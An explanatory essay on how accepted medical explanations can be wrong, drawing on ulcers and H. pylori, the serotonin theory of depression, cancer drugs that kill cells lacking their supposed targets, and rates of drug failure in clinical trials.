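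Antibiotics kill many kinds of bacteria, so the 1993 trial alone could not prove that *H. pylori* was responsible. In the 1988 trial, almost all the patients who took tinidazole with cimetidine still had *H. pylori* afterwards, and relapse was common among patients who still had it. An antibiotic that failed to remove the bacterium therefore seems to have given little protection.

Cochrane's *Antibiotics for people with peptic ulcers caused by Helicobacter pylori infection* combines 27 trials of duodenal ulcer recurrence, with 2,509 participants. Ulcers returned in about 13 per cent of people treated to eradicate the bacterium and 64 per cent of untreated people. The reviewers rated this evidence very low quality because of flaws in the trials' design, but the flaws would have to be severe to produce a fivefold difference.

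### Why reducing acid healed ulcers anyway

In people who develop duodenal ulcers, *H. pylori* mostly inflames the lower part of the stomach, where it reduces the release of somatostatin. This hormone normally limits the release of another hormone, gastrin. According to the review *Gastrin*, infected people generally have two to three times the usual fasting level of gastrin. Gastrin stimulates the upper stomach to make acid, and more acid then reaches the duodenum than it can neutralise.

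Acid is therefore one step in how the bacterium causes ulcers. Cimetidine interrupts that step, and the ulcer heals. When the patient stops taking it, the acid returns to a lining that is still inflamed. Four trials in the Cochrane review compared eradication with continued acid suppression. Ulcers returned in 12 per cent of the eradication group and 16 per cent of the acid suppression group, but the trials had only 319 participants in total, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Someone who saw only one treatment's results might reasonably have concluded that it removed the cause.

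*H. pylori* is also an incomplete explanation. The Nobel Assembly's *Press release* (2005), which announced Marshall and Warren's prize, estimates that half of all people carry the bacterium but only 10 to 15 per cent of carriers ever develop an ulcer. Other people develop ulcers without it, often because they take non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs (NSAIDs), such as aspirin and ibuprofen. These painkillers reduce the body's production of prostaglandins, which help maintain the stomach's protective mucus.

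*Role of Helicobacter pylori infection and non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs* combines studies of both causes. Compared with uninfected people who took no NSAIDs, the odds of an ulcer were about 18 times as high with the infection, 19 times with NSAIDs and 61 times with both. The last figure is very uncertain, with a plausible range of 10 to 373. *Eradication of Helicobacter pylori and risk of peptic ulcers* (2002) adds some experimental evidence that the two causes interact. Researchers randomly gave antibiotics or placebos to infected patients about to start long-term NSAID treatment. According to a clinical summary distributed by Skyscape, the probability of an ulcer after six months was 12 per cent with eradication and 34 per cent without.

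The share of ulcers due to each cause also changes over time. In 2005 the Nobel Assembly attributed more than 90 per cent of duodenal ulcers to *H. pylori*. The *Vth Brazilian Consensus Conference on Helicobacter pylori Infection*, published in 2026, cites a recent study of 26,785 Koreans in which the bacterium was the main risk factor for 42 per cent of peptic ulcers and aspirin or other NSAIDs for 36 per cent, while 22 per cent had no identifiable risk factor. The bacterium has become less common, and more people take these painkillers.

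The acid theory was true but incomplete. Because of what it left out, many patients took drugs for years or had part of the stomach removed when a short course of antibiotics could have cured them. *Five Advances for Benign Foregut Surgery in the Last 50 Years* reports that planned operations for ulcers had disappeared by the early 1990s.

### Antidepressants found by chance

Serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine are monoamines, a family of chemicals that nerve cells use to signal to one another. In the 1950s doctors noticed that iproniazid, a tuberculosis drug, lifted patients' mood. Iproniazid slows the breakdown of monoamines. Imipramine, which psychiatrists first tried for schizophrenia, also relieved depression. It keeps monoamines between nerve cells for longer. Reserpine, a blood pressure drug, depletes monoamines and appeared to make some patients depressed.

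According to the review *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, researchers inferred from such observations that a shortage of monoamines contributes to depression. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant?* (Möller and Falkai, 2023) dates the serotonin version to 1967. The reserpine evidence was important because it seemed to show the reverse effect, that lowering monoamines worsens mood. The National Elf Service, a website that summarises health research, notes that later work has challenged this evidence.

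Selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors, or SSRIs, made the theory famous in the 1990s. A nerve cell releases serotonin into the gap between it and the next cell, and a protein called the serotonin transporter carries it back. SSRIs such as fluoxetine (Prozac) block the transporter, so more serotonin stays in the gap.

People who cite SSRIs as evidence that depression comes from a shortage of serotonin often fail to distinguish three claims: that the drugs relieve depression, that they block the reuptake of serotonin, and that low serotonin causes depression. The third doesn't follow from the first two, because blocking reuptake might help people whose serotonin was normal to begin with, much as a hearing aid helps by making speech louder even when others speak at a normal volume.

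Nobody seriously disputes that SSRIs block serotonin reuptake, and trials support the claim that they relieve depression, though the average benefit is modest. In 2018 Cipriani and colleagues combined 522 trials of 21 antidepressants, with 116,477 participants, and found that every drug did better than a placebo. They counted patients as responding if their symptom score fell by at least half. The odds of responding were 1.37 times as high as on placebo with the weakest drug, reboxetine, and 2.13 times as high with the strongest, amitriptyline. If 35 of every 100 patients respond to a placebo, about 42 would respond to reboxetine and 53 to amitriptyline.

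McCormack (2018), in *Effectiveness of antidepressants*, notes that Cipriani and colleagues considered 82 per cent of these trials to be at moderate or high risk of bias, and that drug companies funded 78 per cent. But industry funding did not substantially affect the results. In 2022 Marc Stone and colleagues analysed records of more than 73,000 patients from trials submitted to the US drug regulator, and estimated that about 15 per cent benefit substantially beyond the placebo effect. So a minority of patients may benefit greatly even though the average benefit is small.

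Reboxetine raises noradrenaline and has little direct effect on serotonin. If the success of SSRIs showed that a shortage of serotonin causes depression, the success of reboxetine would show that a shortage of noradrenaline does.

### Six tests of the serotonin theory

In *The serotonin theory of depression*, Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022) left the drugs aside and asked whether depressed people have less serotonin or less serotonin activity. Their umbrella review, a review of existing reviews, also included some very large individual analyses and covered six kinds of evidence.

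| Evidence | What the theory would lead one to expect | What Moncrieff and colleagues found |
|---|---|---|
| Serotonin and its breakdown product in body fluids | Lower levels in depression | No link with depression; antidepressant users had less serotonin in their blood |
| 5-HT1A receptors, some of which restrain serotonin release | More receptors | No difference, or fewer |
| Serotonin transporter | More transporter | Less in some brain areas, but not consistently the same ones |
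| Lowering serotonin through diet | Worse mood | No effect in most healthy volunteers; worse mood in some vulnerable people |
| Variants of the transporter gene | A link with depression | None in the largest study, of 115,257 people |
| The same gene combined with stress | A link with depression | None in the two largest studies |

They concluded that there was no convincing evidence that lower serotonin causes depression or even accompanies it.

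The genetic studies are the largest and most careful, but they test the theory less directly than their size suggests. Many genes contribute to depression, so finding no effect from one of them does not rule out a role for the serotonin system. Moncrieff and colleagues themselves note that the suspected variant reduces the amount of transporter, which should leave more serotonin between cells. The theory would therefore have had trouble explaining a link with depression too. The 2026 review *Neurobiological mechanisms and brain network dysfunction in major depressive disorder* also notes that measurements in blood are a poor substitute for measurements in the brain.

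Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues (2023), in *A leaky umbrella has little value*, objected to how the review interpreted brain scans. They argue that most 5-HT1A receptors are on the cells that receive serotonin, so having fewer could mean a weaker signal instead of a stronger one. Similarly, a shortage of transporter could mean fewer serotonin cells. If so, the scans are compatible with either more or less serotonin activity and don't give either side much support.

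Jauhar and colleagues' strongest objection concerns experiments that lower serotonin. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food, and a drink that contains other amino acids but no tryptophan is thought to lower serotonin within several hours. In eight groups of people who had recovered from depression and were taking no antidepressants, this worsened mood by an average of 1.9 standard deviations, a very large effect. The estimate was imprecise and fell to 1.06 without one unusual result. Moncrieff and colleagues included the 1.9 figure in a table, but in their text they described the effect across all patients with depression as only slightly greater than that of a sham drink. Jauhar and colleagues are right that this gives the wrong impression.

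It is less clear what the experiments show about the cause of depression. Some patients had previously taken antidepressants, which may have made them more sensitive to the loss of serotonin. Moncrieff and colleagues also question whether the drink reliably lowers serotonin in the brain. Even if it does, the result shows that some people need normal serotonin to stay well after an episode of depression, not that their serotonin was low when they first fell ill.

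Other critics replied that psychiatrists had given up the simple theory long ago. Psychiatric Times' *The Serotonin Fixation* compares refuting it to refuting the medieval idea that black bile causes depression. Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2023) asked in the subtitle of *The serotonin hypothesis of depression* how the theory could be "both long discarded and still supported". Some of the disagreement is over what "serotonin theory" means, since one can reject the claim that low serotonin causes depression and still believe that serotonin affects mood in people prone to depression. But Jauhar and colleagues also write that the proven efficacy of SSRIs "lends credibility" to their position, which is close to the inference that misled people about acid.

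The review does not show that antidepressants don't work. A drug can work even when the accepted cause of the disease turns out to be wrong. Cimetidine, for example, healed ulcers just as well after doctors learned about *H. pylori*.

### Recent scans

*Brain Serotonin Release Is Reduced in Patients With Depression*, by Erritzoe, Godlewska and colleagues, describes a study in which volunteers took amphetamine, which makes nerve cells release serotonin. The researchers used a radioactive tracer to estimate how much was released, and found less in the depressed group. This is closer to a direct test than most earlier work, but the study was small, with 17 patients and 20 controls according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Researchers claim to have first direct evidence serotonin release is reduced*. Five of the patients had Parkinson's disease, which can itself damage serotonin cells.

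*Sex hormones and serotonin 4 receptor brain binding in men* (2025) reports that depressed men have fewer of another kind of serotonin receptor, as the same group had found earlier in a mostly female sample. In healthy people, raising serotonin lowers the number of these receptors, so the finding might suggest that depressed people have more serotonin, though the researchers caution that the relationship may be different in depression. Although the result is good evidence that the serotonin system differs in depressed people, it is poor evidence that they have too little serotonin.

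Matheson, Lundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent increases in serotonin 1B receptor binding following ketamine and electroconvulsive therapy*, combined scans from several centres and found that both treatments increase binding to another serotonin receptor, 1B. Neither treatment works by blocking serotonin reuptake. The increase might help cause recovery or result from it, and scans before and after treatment cannot show which.

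### The delay, and a rival target

SSRIs begin to block serotonin reuptake within hours, but *The Antidepressant Action of Fluoxetine Involves the Inhibition of Dlx5/6* reports that fluoxetine's benefits typically appear only after three or four weeks. This delay counts against the idea that patients feel better as soon as their serotonin rises. Extra serotonin could still play a role by starting a slower process, such as the growth of new connections between nerve cells.

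Eero Castrén and colleagues in Helsinki have proposed that antidepressants can start this process without serotonin. They report that the drugs attach directly to TrkB, the receptor for BDNF, a protein that helps nerve cells grow and form connections. On this account, this makes TrkB more responsive to the brain's own BDNF. The main evidence comes from changing a single amino acid in the receptor, as geneticists did with the receptor for anaesthetics. *Positive Allosteric Modulators of Trk Receptors for the Treatment of Alzheimer's Disease* describes how this change, Y433F, disrupts several of the drugs' effects on nerve cells and memory in laboratory experiments.

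The same review notes that fluoxetine also binds to another receptor for growth proteins, which makes these results harder to interpret. The altered amino acid is in a part of TrkB that responds to cholesterol, so changing it might impair the receptor in other ways. *Mechanisms of Psychedelic Metaplasticity*, a November 2026 review, still treats the related claim that psychedelic drugs bind to TrkB as contested.

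Supporters of the TrkB theory published a further test in July 2026. *Fingolimod Acutely Facilitates the Activation of TRKB in a BDNF-dependent Manner* reports that fingolimod, a multiple sclerosis drug, makes TrkB molecules pair up, an early step in their activation, but has no such effect on the Y433F version. This strengthens the case that drugs can act on TrkB at this site, but doesn't show that people recover from depression because of that action. A more telling test would be whether fingolimod relieves depression at doses that activate TrkB in the brain.

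Evidence also suggests that the serotonin transporter matters. In 2016 Nackenoff and colleagues reported on mice with a slightly altered transporter that still carried serotonin but resisted fluoxetine and citalopram, another SSRI. In these mice the drugs lost their usual effects on behaviour. Changing TrkB can also abolish an SSRI's effects in mice. The two results are compatible if the drugs need both proteins, just as an ulcer may need both acid and a bacterium. However, mouse behaviour is an uncertain guide to human depression.

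### What removal can and cannot show

If removing something stops an effect, the effect depended on it, at least under those conditions. By this test, ulcers depend on both acid and *H. pylori*, so the test could not show which came first. Researchers could find that out only by removing each and observing the other. Drugs that reduce acid leave the bacterium and the inflammation in place, while eradicating the bacterium returns gastrin, the hormone that stimulates acid secretion, to normal. This suggests the infection drives the excess acid. Researchers who use ablation on neural networks face the same difficulty, because a component can be necessary for a behaviour without being where the behaviour originates.

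When removing something has no effect, the result is also hard to interpret. Healthy volunteers generally stay cheerful after the tryptophan-free drink, so a few hours of low serotonin are evidently not enough to make most people depressed. But the experiment is weak evidence about what several years of low serotonin would do, and nobody could ethically run it for that long.

Trials of SSRIs add serotonin activity without first establishing that any was missing, so they are not removal experiments. The ulcer trials were more informative because doctors could test for the bacterium before and after treatment, then compare relapse rates between patients who had lost it and those who still had it. Psychiatrists have no comparable routine test for a serotonin shortage in a patient's brain, so they cannot yet check whether the people who recover on SSRIs are the ones who had a shortage.

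## Cancer drugs that kill cells lacking their targets

Cancer researchers can delete a drug's supposed target from human tumour cells in a dish and see whether the drug still kills the cells, a test that is rarely possible for depression. One laboratory reported that twelve drugs worked just as well without their supposed targets, so the accepted explanations of how they killed cancer cells were wrong about which component the drugs acted on.

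### How a drug gets its stated target

Many modern cancer drugs are designed to block a single protein that tumour cells need to grow. The protein is often a kinase, an enzyme that changes the behaviour of other proteins by attaching phosphate to them. One kinase, MELK, looked like a promising target for more than a decade. Settleman, Sawyers and Hunter (2018), in *Challenges in validating candidate therapeutic targets in cancer*, counted 33 articles that presented it as one. Of these, 20 reported that tumours make unusually large amounts of MELK, and 15 linked high levels to worse outcomes for patients. In 23, silencing the gene held back cancer cells or tumours in mice, and in 19, a drug that inhibits MELK had the same effect. By 2017, four clinical trials of one such drug, OTS167, had begun.

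Each of these kinds of evidence can mislead. To show that a drug binds to a protein, chemists mix the two in a test tube and measure how much of the drug it takes to halve the protein's activity. They may also use X-rays to see where the drug sits. OTS167 does bind to MELK, and researchers have published a structure of the two together. But human cells contain about 500 kinases with similar pockets for ATP, the molecule that supplies the phosphate, so a drug that fits one kinase often fits others.

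A drug may work mainly through a protein other than the one it binds most tightly. Ralimetinib's developers designed it to inhibit a kinase called p38α. *Inhibition of a lower potency target drives the anticancer activity* reports that the drug slows cancer cells mainly by inhibiting EGFR, a receptor that promotes cell growth, even though it is more than 30 times weaker against EGFR than against p38α. Deleting p38α and its close relative p38β didn't change the drug's effect, but a mutation in EGFR blocked it. Partly blocking EGFR may be enough to stop the growth of cells that can do without p38α entirely.

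Gene silencing usually relies on RNA interference. A cell makes a protein by reading a temporary RNA copy of the gene, and researchers add short pieces of RNA that match this copy and cause the cell to destroy it. But a short piece of RNA may also partly match the copies of other genes. Cells need many genes in order to divide, so accidentally silencing one of them can make the intended gene look essential. In one earlier screen for genes that control cell division, all 34 of the top-scoring RNAs lowered the level of Mad2, a protein that none of them was supposed to affect.

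The association between MELK and deadly tumours has a simpler explanation. Giuliano, Lin and colleagues (2018) found in *MELK expression correlates with tumor mitotic activity* that tumours with more dividing cells contain more MELK. Fast-growing tumours tend to be more dangerous, so MELK can predict a patient's survival without contributing to the disease.

This also weakens a common check on gene silencing. Researchers confirm that their RNA has worked by measuring whether the gene's protein has declined. But MELK declines whenever cells stop dividing, so an RNA that harmed the cells in some other way could appear to have silenced MELK. The 33 articles were weaker support than their number suggests, because many used methods with the same flaws, and a toxic side effect would have produced the same results as a true dependence on MELK.

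### Cells without MELK

Jason Sheltzer told Wang, in *The Serendipitous Off-Target Explorer*, that his team at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory had chosen MELK as a positive control, a gene whose removal should reliably stop cancer cells from growing. When the cells kept growing, the team assumed for a long time that it had made a mistake.

Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2017) describe the experiments in *CRISPR/Cas9 mutagenesis invalidates a putative cancer dependency targeted in on-going clinical trials*. CRISPR uses a guide RNA to bring a cutting enzyme to a chosen place in the DNA. The cell repairs the cut imperfectly, which often leaves the gene unable to make a working protein. CRISPR can also cut in the wrong place, but it is unlikely to hit the same wrong genes as RNA interference, so researchers can use each method to check the other.

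In one experiment the researchers cut MELK in some of the cells in a dish and made those cells glow green. If cancer cells need MELK, the green cells should disappear as the others outgrow them. In seven lines of triple-negative breast cancer, an aggressive type that was supposed to depend on MELK, cutting genes that cells need to copy their DNA reduced the green share 5-fold to 100-fold. Cutting MELK never reduced it more than 2.5-fold, which was similar to the effect of cutting DNA that cells can do without. Six lines from other cancers gave the same result, so none of the 13 lines appeared to need MELK.

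The researchers then gave OTS167 to cells with and without MELK. In one breast cancer line, the concentration that halved growth averaged 10 nanomolar in cells with MELK and 11 nanomolar in cells without it. OTS167 also kept many cells from finishing division, which left them with several nuclei, but removing MELK did not have this effect. These results count against both the claim that the cancer cells need MELK and the claim that OTS167 kills them by blocking it.

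A second group soon reached the same conclusion. Settleman and colleagues note that it included several researchers who had earlier argued for MELK as a target. The group deleted the gene, degraded the protein and made a more selective MELK inhibitor, which did not significantly slow the cells. It also retested some of the RNAs from the earlier work and concluded that they had probably acted on other genes.

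Cells without MELK might still survive because they adapt to losing it. After a gene is deleted, a single cell has to multiply into several million before anyone can test them, which gives the cells time to acquire helpful mutations. Giuliano and colleagues therefore used the new selective inhibitor to block MELK suddenly, and the cells still grew normally. They also injected cells into mice, and tumours formed after 23 of 34 injections of cells without MELK and 24 of 34 injections of cells with it.

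The dispute over MELK is not fully settled. *The role of MELK in cancer*, a 2026 review, reports that losing MELK has little effect on triple-negative breast cancer cells in crowded dishes but severely limits the growth of colonies from sparse cells. Giuliano and colleagues had tested sparse cells from four cancer lines, two of them triple-negative, and found no such defect. Some cells may need MELK under some conditions, but that would do little to support the claim that OTS167 kills cancer cells by blocking MELK. According to the review, a response to this drug is not enough to show that cells depend on MELK.

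### Twelve drugs and seven targets

Lin, Giuliano and colleagues (2019), in *Off-target toxicity is a common mechanism of action of cancer drugs*, extended the test to other drugs, bringing the total to 12 drugs aimed at seven proteins, including MELK (Sheltzer 2022, *Off-target Activity of Targeted Therapies Undergoing Clinical Trials in Cancer*). About 30 clinical trials had used these drugs. Cancer cells were thought to need six of the seven proteins, but the team found no sign of this in 32 cell lines from more than a dozen types of cancer. The team then completely deleted each target in at least three cancer types, and none of the 12 drugs became less effective.

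Sheltzer's team also investigated why earlier researchers had reached different conclusions. For example, published experiments had found that RNAs aimed at a kinase called PAK4 killed colon cancer cells, and the drug company Pfizer had taken a PAK4 inhibitor into trials. The team bought two of the same RNAs and tested them on the same type of cell. The RNAs lowered the level of PAK4 and killed the cells, as reported, but they killed cells with no PAK4 gene equally well. Repeating the original experiment would only have strengthened confidence in the wrong explanation.

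Sheltzer says that the team deliberately chose drugs for which nobody had found a target mutation that made cells resistant, because it suspected that such drugs were more likely to be mislabelled. The results therefore don't show that nearly all cancer drugs have the wrong target. A few drugs passed the test, but Sheltzer left most of them out of the talk for lack of time. One drug that passed was nutlin-3a, which should kill cells by activating the protein p53. It killed cells that had p53 and had no effect on cells without it.

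The results have other limits. The researchers measured only whether cells could multiply in a dish, so a target might still help a tumour grow blood vessels or evade the immune system. Deleting a gene also removes all of its protein, while a drug may block only 90 or 95 per cent of the protein's activity. And a drug might attack two proteins, when attacking either would be enough to kill the cell. It would then still kill cells lacking one of them, even though it acts on that protein too.

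Long, Bhattacharjee and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this last possibility in *A clinical-stage oncology compound selectively targets drug-resistant cancers*. They studied PAC-1, a drug whose developers believed it activates caspase-3, an enzyme that takes cells apart. Two similar enzymes, caspase-6 and caspase-7, might have substituted for caspase-3 when it was missing, so the researchers removed all three from four cancer cell lines. PAC-1 killed the cells as easily as before.

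Another dispute concerns HDAC6, the enzyme that the drug ricolinostat is supposed to inhibit. Sheltzer's team found that the drug kills cells without HDAC6. But Zeleke (2023) describes a small trial of ricolinostat with chemotherapy in which some breast cancers responded, and an "HDAC6 score" showed promise for predicting which ones. The score might be useful even if HDAC6 is not how the drug works, just as MELK predicts survival without driving tumours. Defending HDAC6 as the target would require showing that deleting it from high-scoring cells protects them from ricolinostat.

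### Finding the real target of OTS964

Deleting a drug's supposed target can show that an explanation is wrong without suggesting a better one. Sheltzer's team had the most success finding a drug's real target with OTS964, which its developers thought inhibited a kinase called PBK. Cells without PBK were just as sensitive to the drug.

To find OTS964's real target, the researchers took colon cancer cells that mutate unusually often and exposed them to a dose that killed about 99.9 per cent of them. Over several weeks, the survivors grew into small colonies. The researchers sequenced the colonies' protein-coding DNA, hoping to find a mutation that stopped the drug from binding to its target. Every resistant colony they examined had the same mutation, which replaced the amino acid glycine with serine in a kinase called CDK11.

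This did not prove that the change caused the resistance. Cells with a high mutation rate accumulate many changes, and several colonies might have inherited one that didn't affect resistance from the same ancestor. The researchers therefore used CRISPR to introduce the CDK11 mutation into four cancer cell lines that had never encountered the drug, then gave each a normally lethal dose. Cells with the mutation survived. When the researchers cut the CDK11 gene without supplying the mutation, the cells died.

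Sheltzer calls the mutation "both necessary and sufficient" for resistance, but the experiment shows only that it is sufficient. Cells might also become resistant in other ways, such as by pumping the drug out. A resistance mutation also doesn't always identify the drug's target, because a mutation that made a pump more active could protect cells even though the pump wasn't the target.

Later evidence makes that kind of mistake unlikely for CDK11. *On-target toxicity limits the efficacy of CDK11 inhibition against cancers* (Julian, Crozier and colleagues, 2025) reports that OTS964 blocked 72 per cent of CDK11 in a cell extract at a dose that did not significantly inhibit any other kinase they measured. The protective mutation also stopped protecting cells when they combined it with a second mutation that disables CDK11, so the cells survive because they have a working CDK11 that the drug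 cannot block. Other researchers have determined the structure of the drug attached to CDK11, and *Therapeutic potential of CDK11 in cancer* (Blazek, 2023) discusses work showing that OTS964 stops cells from editing their RNA properly, which depends on CDK11.

Cancer cells do need CDK11. BioCentury's *CDK11B as a new cancer target* reports that cells without one of the two genes for it died out in all nine cancer types tested. So researchers could not have confirmed the target by deleting it, because no healthy cells would have been left to test the drug on. A resistance mutation avoids this problem because it protects the protein from the drug but leaves it working.

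Healthy cells also need CDK11. *Targeting CDK11 in Rhabdoid Tumor of the Kidney*, published in January 2026, reports that OTS964 extended the median survival of mice with a rare kidney tumour from 37 to 46.5 days, at a dose chosen to avoid the severe bone marrow damage seen at higher doses. Julian and colleagues developed a new CDK11 inhibitor and used mice with the resistance mutation to find out which of its side effects came from blocking CDK11. Many did, so a helpful dose is close to a harmful one. A more selective drug would still cause these side effects, which nobody could have known while they believed the target was PBK.

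Selecting resistant cells is slow, so researchers also look for a drug's target by comparing the drug with others. Long and colleagues compared how 537 cancer cell lines responded to 4,677 compounds and found that the pattern for PAC-1 most resembled that of deferasirox, a drug that removes iron from the body. The correlation was only 0.45, but it led them to test the effect of iron. Adding iron rescued cells from PAC-1, including cells without the three caspases, but not from an ordinary chemotherapy drug. PAC-1 evidently kills cancer cells by depriving them of iron.

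That discovery may help doctors choose patients for PAC-1. In the drug's first trial, two people's tumours shrank substantially, but response did not depend on how much caspase-3 the tumours contained. Long and colleagues found that PAC-1 is especially toxic to cells with large amounts of MDR1, a pump that makes many tumours resistant to chemotherapy. The pump removes PAC-1 more readily once the drug has picked up iron, so the cell loses iron too. Nobody has yet tested whether patients whose tumours have large amounts of MDR1 benefit more.

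Others are applying such comparisons on a larger scale. *DeepTarget predicts anti-cancer mechanisms of action* (2025) describes a program that looks for genes whose loss affects cell lines in the same pattern as a drug does. The program outperformed other recent ones on eight collections of drugs, but the targets of those drugs were already well established, so the results don't show how often stated targets are wrong. Rees, Kocak and colleagues profiled hundreds of cancer drugs across many cell lines in *Unraveling determinants of drug response* (2026). These methods are good at suggesting targets, but a matching pattern is still a correlation, so researchers have to confirm each suggestion by altering the target.

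### Imatinib, a drug that passed

Imatinib, sold as Gleevec, treats chronic myeloid leukaemia. In this cancer, two chromosomes exchange pieces, which joins parts of the genes BCR and ABL. The combined gene makes a permanently active kinase that keeps blood cells multiplying. Imatinib blocks this kinase. *Kinase drug discovery 20 years after imatinib* (Cohen, Cross and Jänne) credits the drug with turning a rapidly fatal disease into a manageable one and reports that more than 100,000 patients now take it daily.

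Imatinib's success alone would not prove that it works by blocking BCR-ABL, just as cimetidine's success did not prove that acid was the original cause of ulcers. Better evidence came in 2001, when Charles Sawyers and colleagues studied nine patients whose leukaemia had returned during treatment. In six, the ABL part of the kinase had the same single amino acid change, at a point where imatinib normally attaches. The other three had acquired extra copies of the BCR-ABL gene. Introducing the amino acid change alone made the kinase resistant to imatinib.

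Resistance to imatinib kept arising through changes to BCR-ABL, and there would have been no reason for that if the drug had been killing leukaemia cells through some other protein. Extra copies of the BCR-ABL gene also fit this account, because a cell that makes more of the kinase needs more of the drug to block it. Chemists later designed ponatinib to fit the altered kinase, and it works in many patients whom imatinib no longer helps. The explanation that imatinib works by blocking BCR-ABL thus predicted both how the treatment would fail and how to restore it. Imatinib does inhibit several other kinases, which makes it useful against some other tumours, but its effect on this leukaemia depends on BCR-ABL.

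### Iniparib and the case against PARP

People credited the wrong protein for the effects of OTS167 and OTS964, and they blamed the protein PARP when another drug, iniparib, failed. PARP is an enzyme that helps cells repair damaged DNA. The BRCA1 and BRCA2 genes provide another way to repair it, so blocking PARP in tumours where either gene is faulty can leave them with more damage than they can survive.

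Iniparib entered trials as a PARP inhibitor. In a trial published in 2011, 123 patients with advanced triple-negative breast cancer received chemotherapy with or without iniparib. Median survival was 12.3 months with iniparib and 7.7 months without it. A trial of 519 patients then found no significant improvement in survival. Many people took this as a serious setback for PARP inhibitors in general.

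In 2012 two research groups reported that iniparib hardly inhibits PARP in cells and instead reacts with many unrelated proteins. Unlike real PARP inhibitors, it was not especially toxic to cells that lack the BRCA repair route. Both the encouraging first trial and the later failed one were therefore almost no evidence about whether blocking PARP helps patients.

The error probably reduced confidence in drugs that did inhibit PARP, though it is hard to say how much. In December 2011 AstraZeneca halted plans for large ovarian cancer trials of olaparib, a real PARP inhibitor, and wrote off $285 million. The company said this was mainly because olaparib had delayed the disease in its own trial but seemed unlikely to extend survival. AstraZeneca revived the drug in 2013, and US regulators approved it the following year for some ovarian cancers with BRCA mutations. PARP inhibitors are now a standard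 treatment for several cancers.

In the iniparib trials, hundreds of people with advanced cancer took a drug because researchers thought it inhibited PARP, which it barely did. The researchers could have discovered this beforehand by treating cells with iniparib and measuring whether PARP still worked.

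## How often accepted explanations in medicine fail

Sheltzer's team tested cancer drugs whose supposed mechanisms it already doubted, so its results cannot give a general failure rate. To estimate that rate fairly, someone would have to list the mechanistic explanations that doctors accepted at some date, whether or not they survived, and count those that later turned out to be wrong. Nobody seems to have done this. The essay *measuring drug target success* says that drugs often work differently from how researchers first thought, which is probably true, but it gives no figure.

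Researchers have measured several related rates, such as how often drugs fail because they don't help patients and how often trials overturn established treatments. The percentages vary enormously, mainly because they are percentages of different things.

### Why drugs fail in trials

A new drug usually goes through three phases of trials. Phase I mainly tests safety in a small number of people, phase II looks for signs that the drug helps patients, and phase III tests this in larger groups. In *Need for NAMs*, Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues (2026) combined published figures going back to 1963 and found that about 91 per cent of the drugs that entered trials in the 2010s were never approved, a similar share to that in the 1960s.

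Drugs that fail in phase II or later trials most often fail because they don't work well enough. PharmaTimes' *Phase II failures on the rise, CMR analysis finds* (2011) describes John Arrowsmith's analysis of 108 phase II failures from 2008 to 2010. Companies gave reasons for 87 of them, and 44 of those failures (51 per cent) were due to lack of efficacy. *Drug Development and the Use of Induced Pluripotent Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocytes* reports similar shares for failures in phase II and beyond. Lack of efficacy accounted for 56 per cent of the 105 explained failures in 2011 and 2012, and 52 per cent of the 174 in 2013 to 2015.

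Arrowsmith's percentage leaves out the 21 failures that companies did not explain. The true share lies between 41 per cent, if none of those drugs failed for lack of efficacy, and 60 per cent, if all of them did.

Filipova and colleagues attribute a higher share of failures, 77 per cent, to biological causes, but these include side effects and problems with how the body absorbs and breaks down the drug. Several of them work for organisations that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, and they present the figure as a sign of the limits of animal tests. In *Six decades of evidence*, their reply to a critic, they agree that many other decisions contribute to failure. They discuss AstraZeneca, which reported raising its success rate from 4 to 19 per cent. The company had changed how it chose targets, doses and patients, among other things, so nobody can tell how much of the improvement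 came from better targets.

Lack of efficacy looks much less common as a reason for stopping a trial early than as a reason for abandoning a drug. In *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage*, Razuvayevskaya, Lopez and colleagues (2024) used a language model to classify the stated reasons why 28,561 trials had stopped early. Of these trials, 7.6 per cent stopped because the treatment seemed not to work or the trial seemed unlikely to show a benefit, while 37 per cent stopped because too few patients enrolled. Arrowsmith's count of abandoned drugs can also include drugs that failed in trials that ran to their planned end.

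Even when a drug clearly doesn't work, the explanation behind it may remain untested. A trial tests that explanation only if enough of the drug reaches the target, binds to it and changes what it does. In *Can the flow of medicines be improved?*, Morgan, Van Der Graaf and colleagues (2012) reviewed 44 phase II programmes at Pfizer and could not tell in 43 per cent of cases whether the trials had tested the mechanism adequately. Iniparib is an extreme example because it hardly inhibited PARP.

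*Clinically Anchored GPCR Drug Discovery* describes a more recent case, the drug cenicriviroc, which blocks two receptors that help draw immune cells into the liver. It appeared to reduce scarring in a phase II trial, but the company stopped the phase III trial because the drug was not working. The early benefit may not have lasted, or too little of the drug may have reached the liver to keep both receptors blocked. Nobody had established how much of the drug was acting there, so the failure is only weak evidence that the receptors were the wrong targets.

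### Targets with genetic support

Genetic evidence gives a better idea of how much the choice of target matters. Some people inherit a variant that makes a protein more or less active. If they develop a disease unusually often or rarely, the protein probably helps to cause or prevent it. Inheriting such a variant is a milder, natural version of deleting a gene from cancer cells, but in whole people.

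In *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024) examined 13,022 pairings of a drug target with a disease that had reached clinical trials. They counted a pair as having genetic support if human genetic studies linked the target to that disease or a very similar one. Pairs with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from phase I to the market. The ratio rose to 3.7 when the evidence came from a database of inherited disorders, most of which result from a fault in a single gene. The responsible gene is usually clearer in such disorders.

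About 10 per cent of drug programmes that enter trials succeed. If 7 per cent of programmes have genetic support, and these are 2.6 times as likely to succeed as the others, then roughly 23 per cent of the supported programmes succeed, compared with 9 per cent of the rest. Badly chosen targets therefore probably explain many failures. But about three-quarters of the drugs with supported targets would still fail, so a target's involvement in a disease is far from a guarantee that a drug aimed at it will work.

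Most of this genetic evidence emerged after the companies had chosen their targets, so it's unlikely that the supported drugs did better simply because companies put more effort into them. But the comparison could still be biased if geneticists are readier to link a disease to a gene when a successful drug already acts on its protein.

Razuvayevskaya and colleagues found that trials stopped for lack of efficacy were less likely to have genetic support, with odds 0.61 times those of other trials. Trials stopped because of COVID-19 showed no such reduction, which is reassuring because the pandemic had nothing to do with whether a target was a good one.

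Trials that stopped for lack of patients also had less genetic support, which the researchers had not expected. They suspect some of these trials ended because people had lost confidence in the treatment. If so, the 7.6 per cent figure for lack of efficacy is too low.

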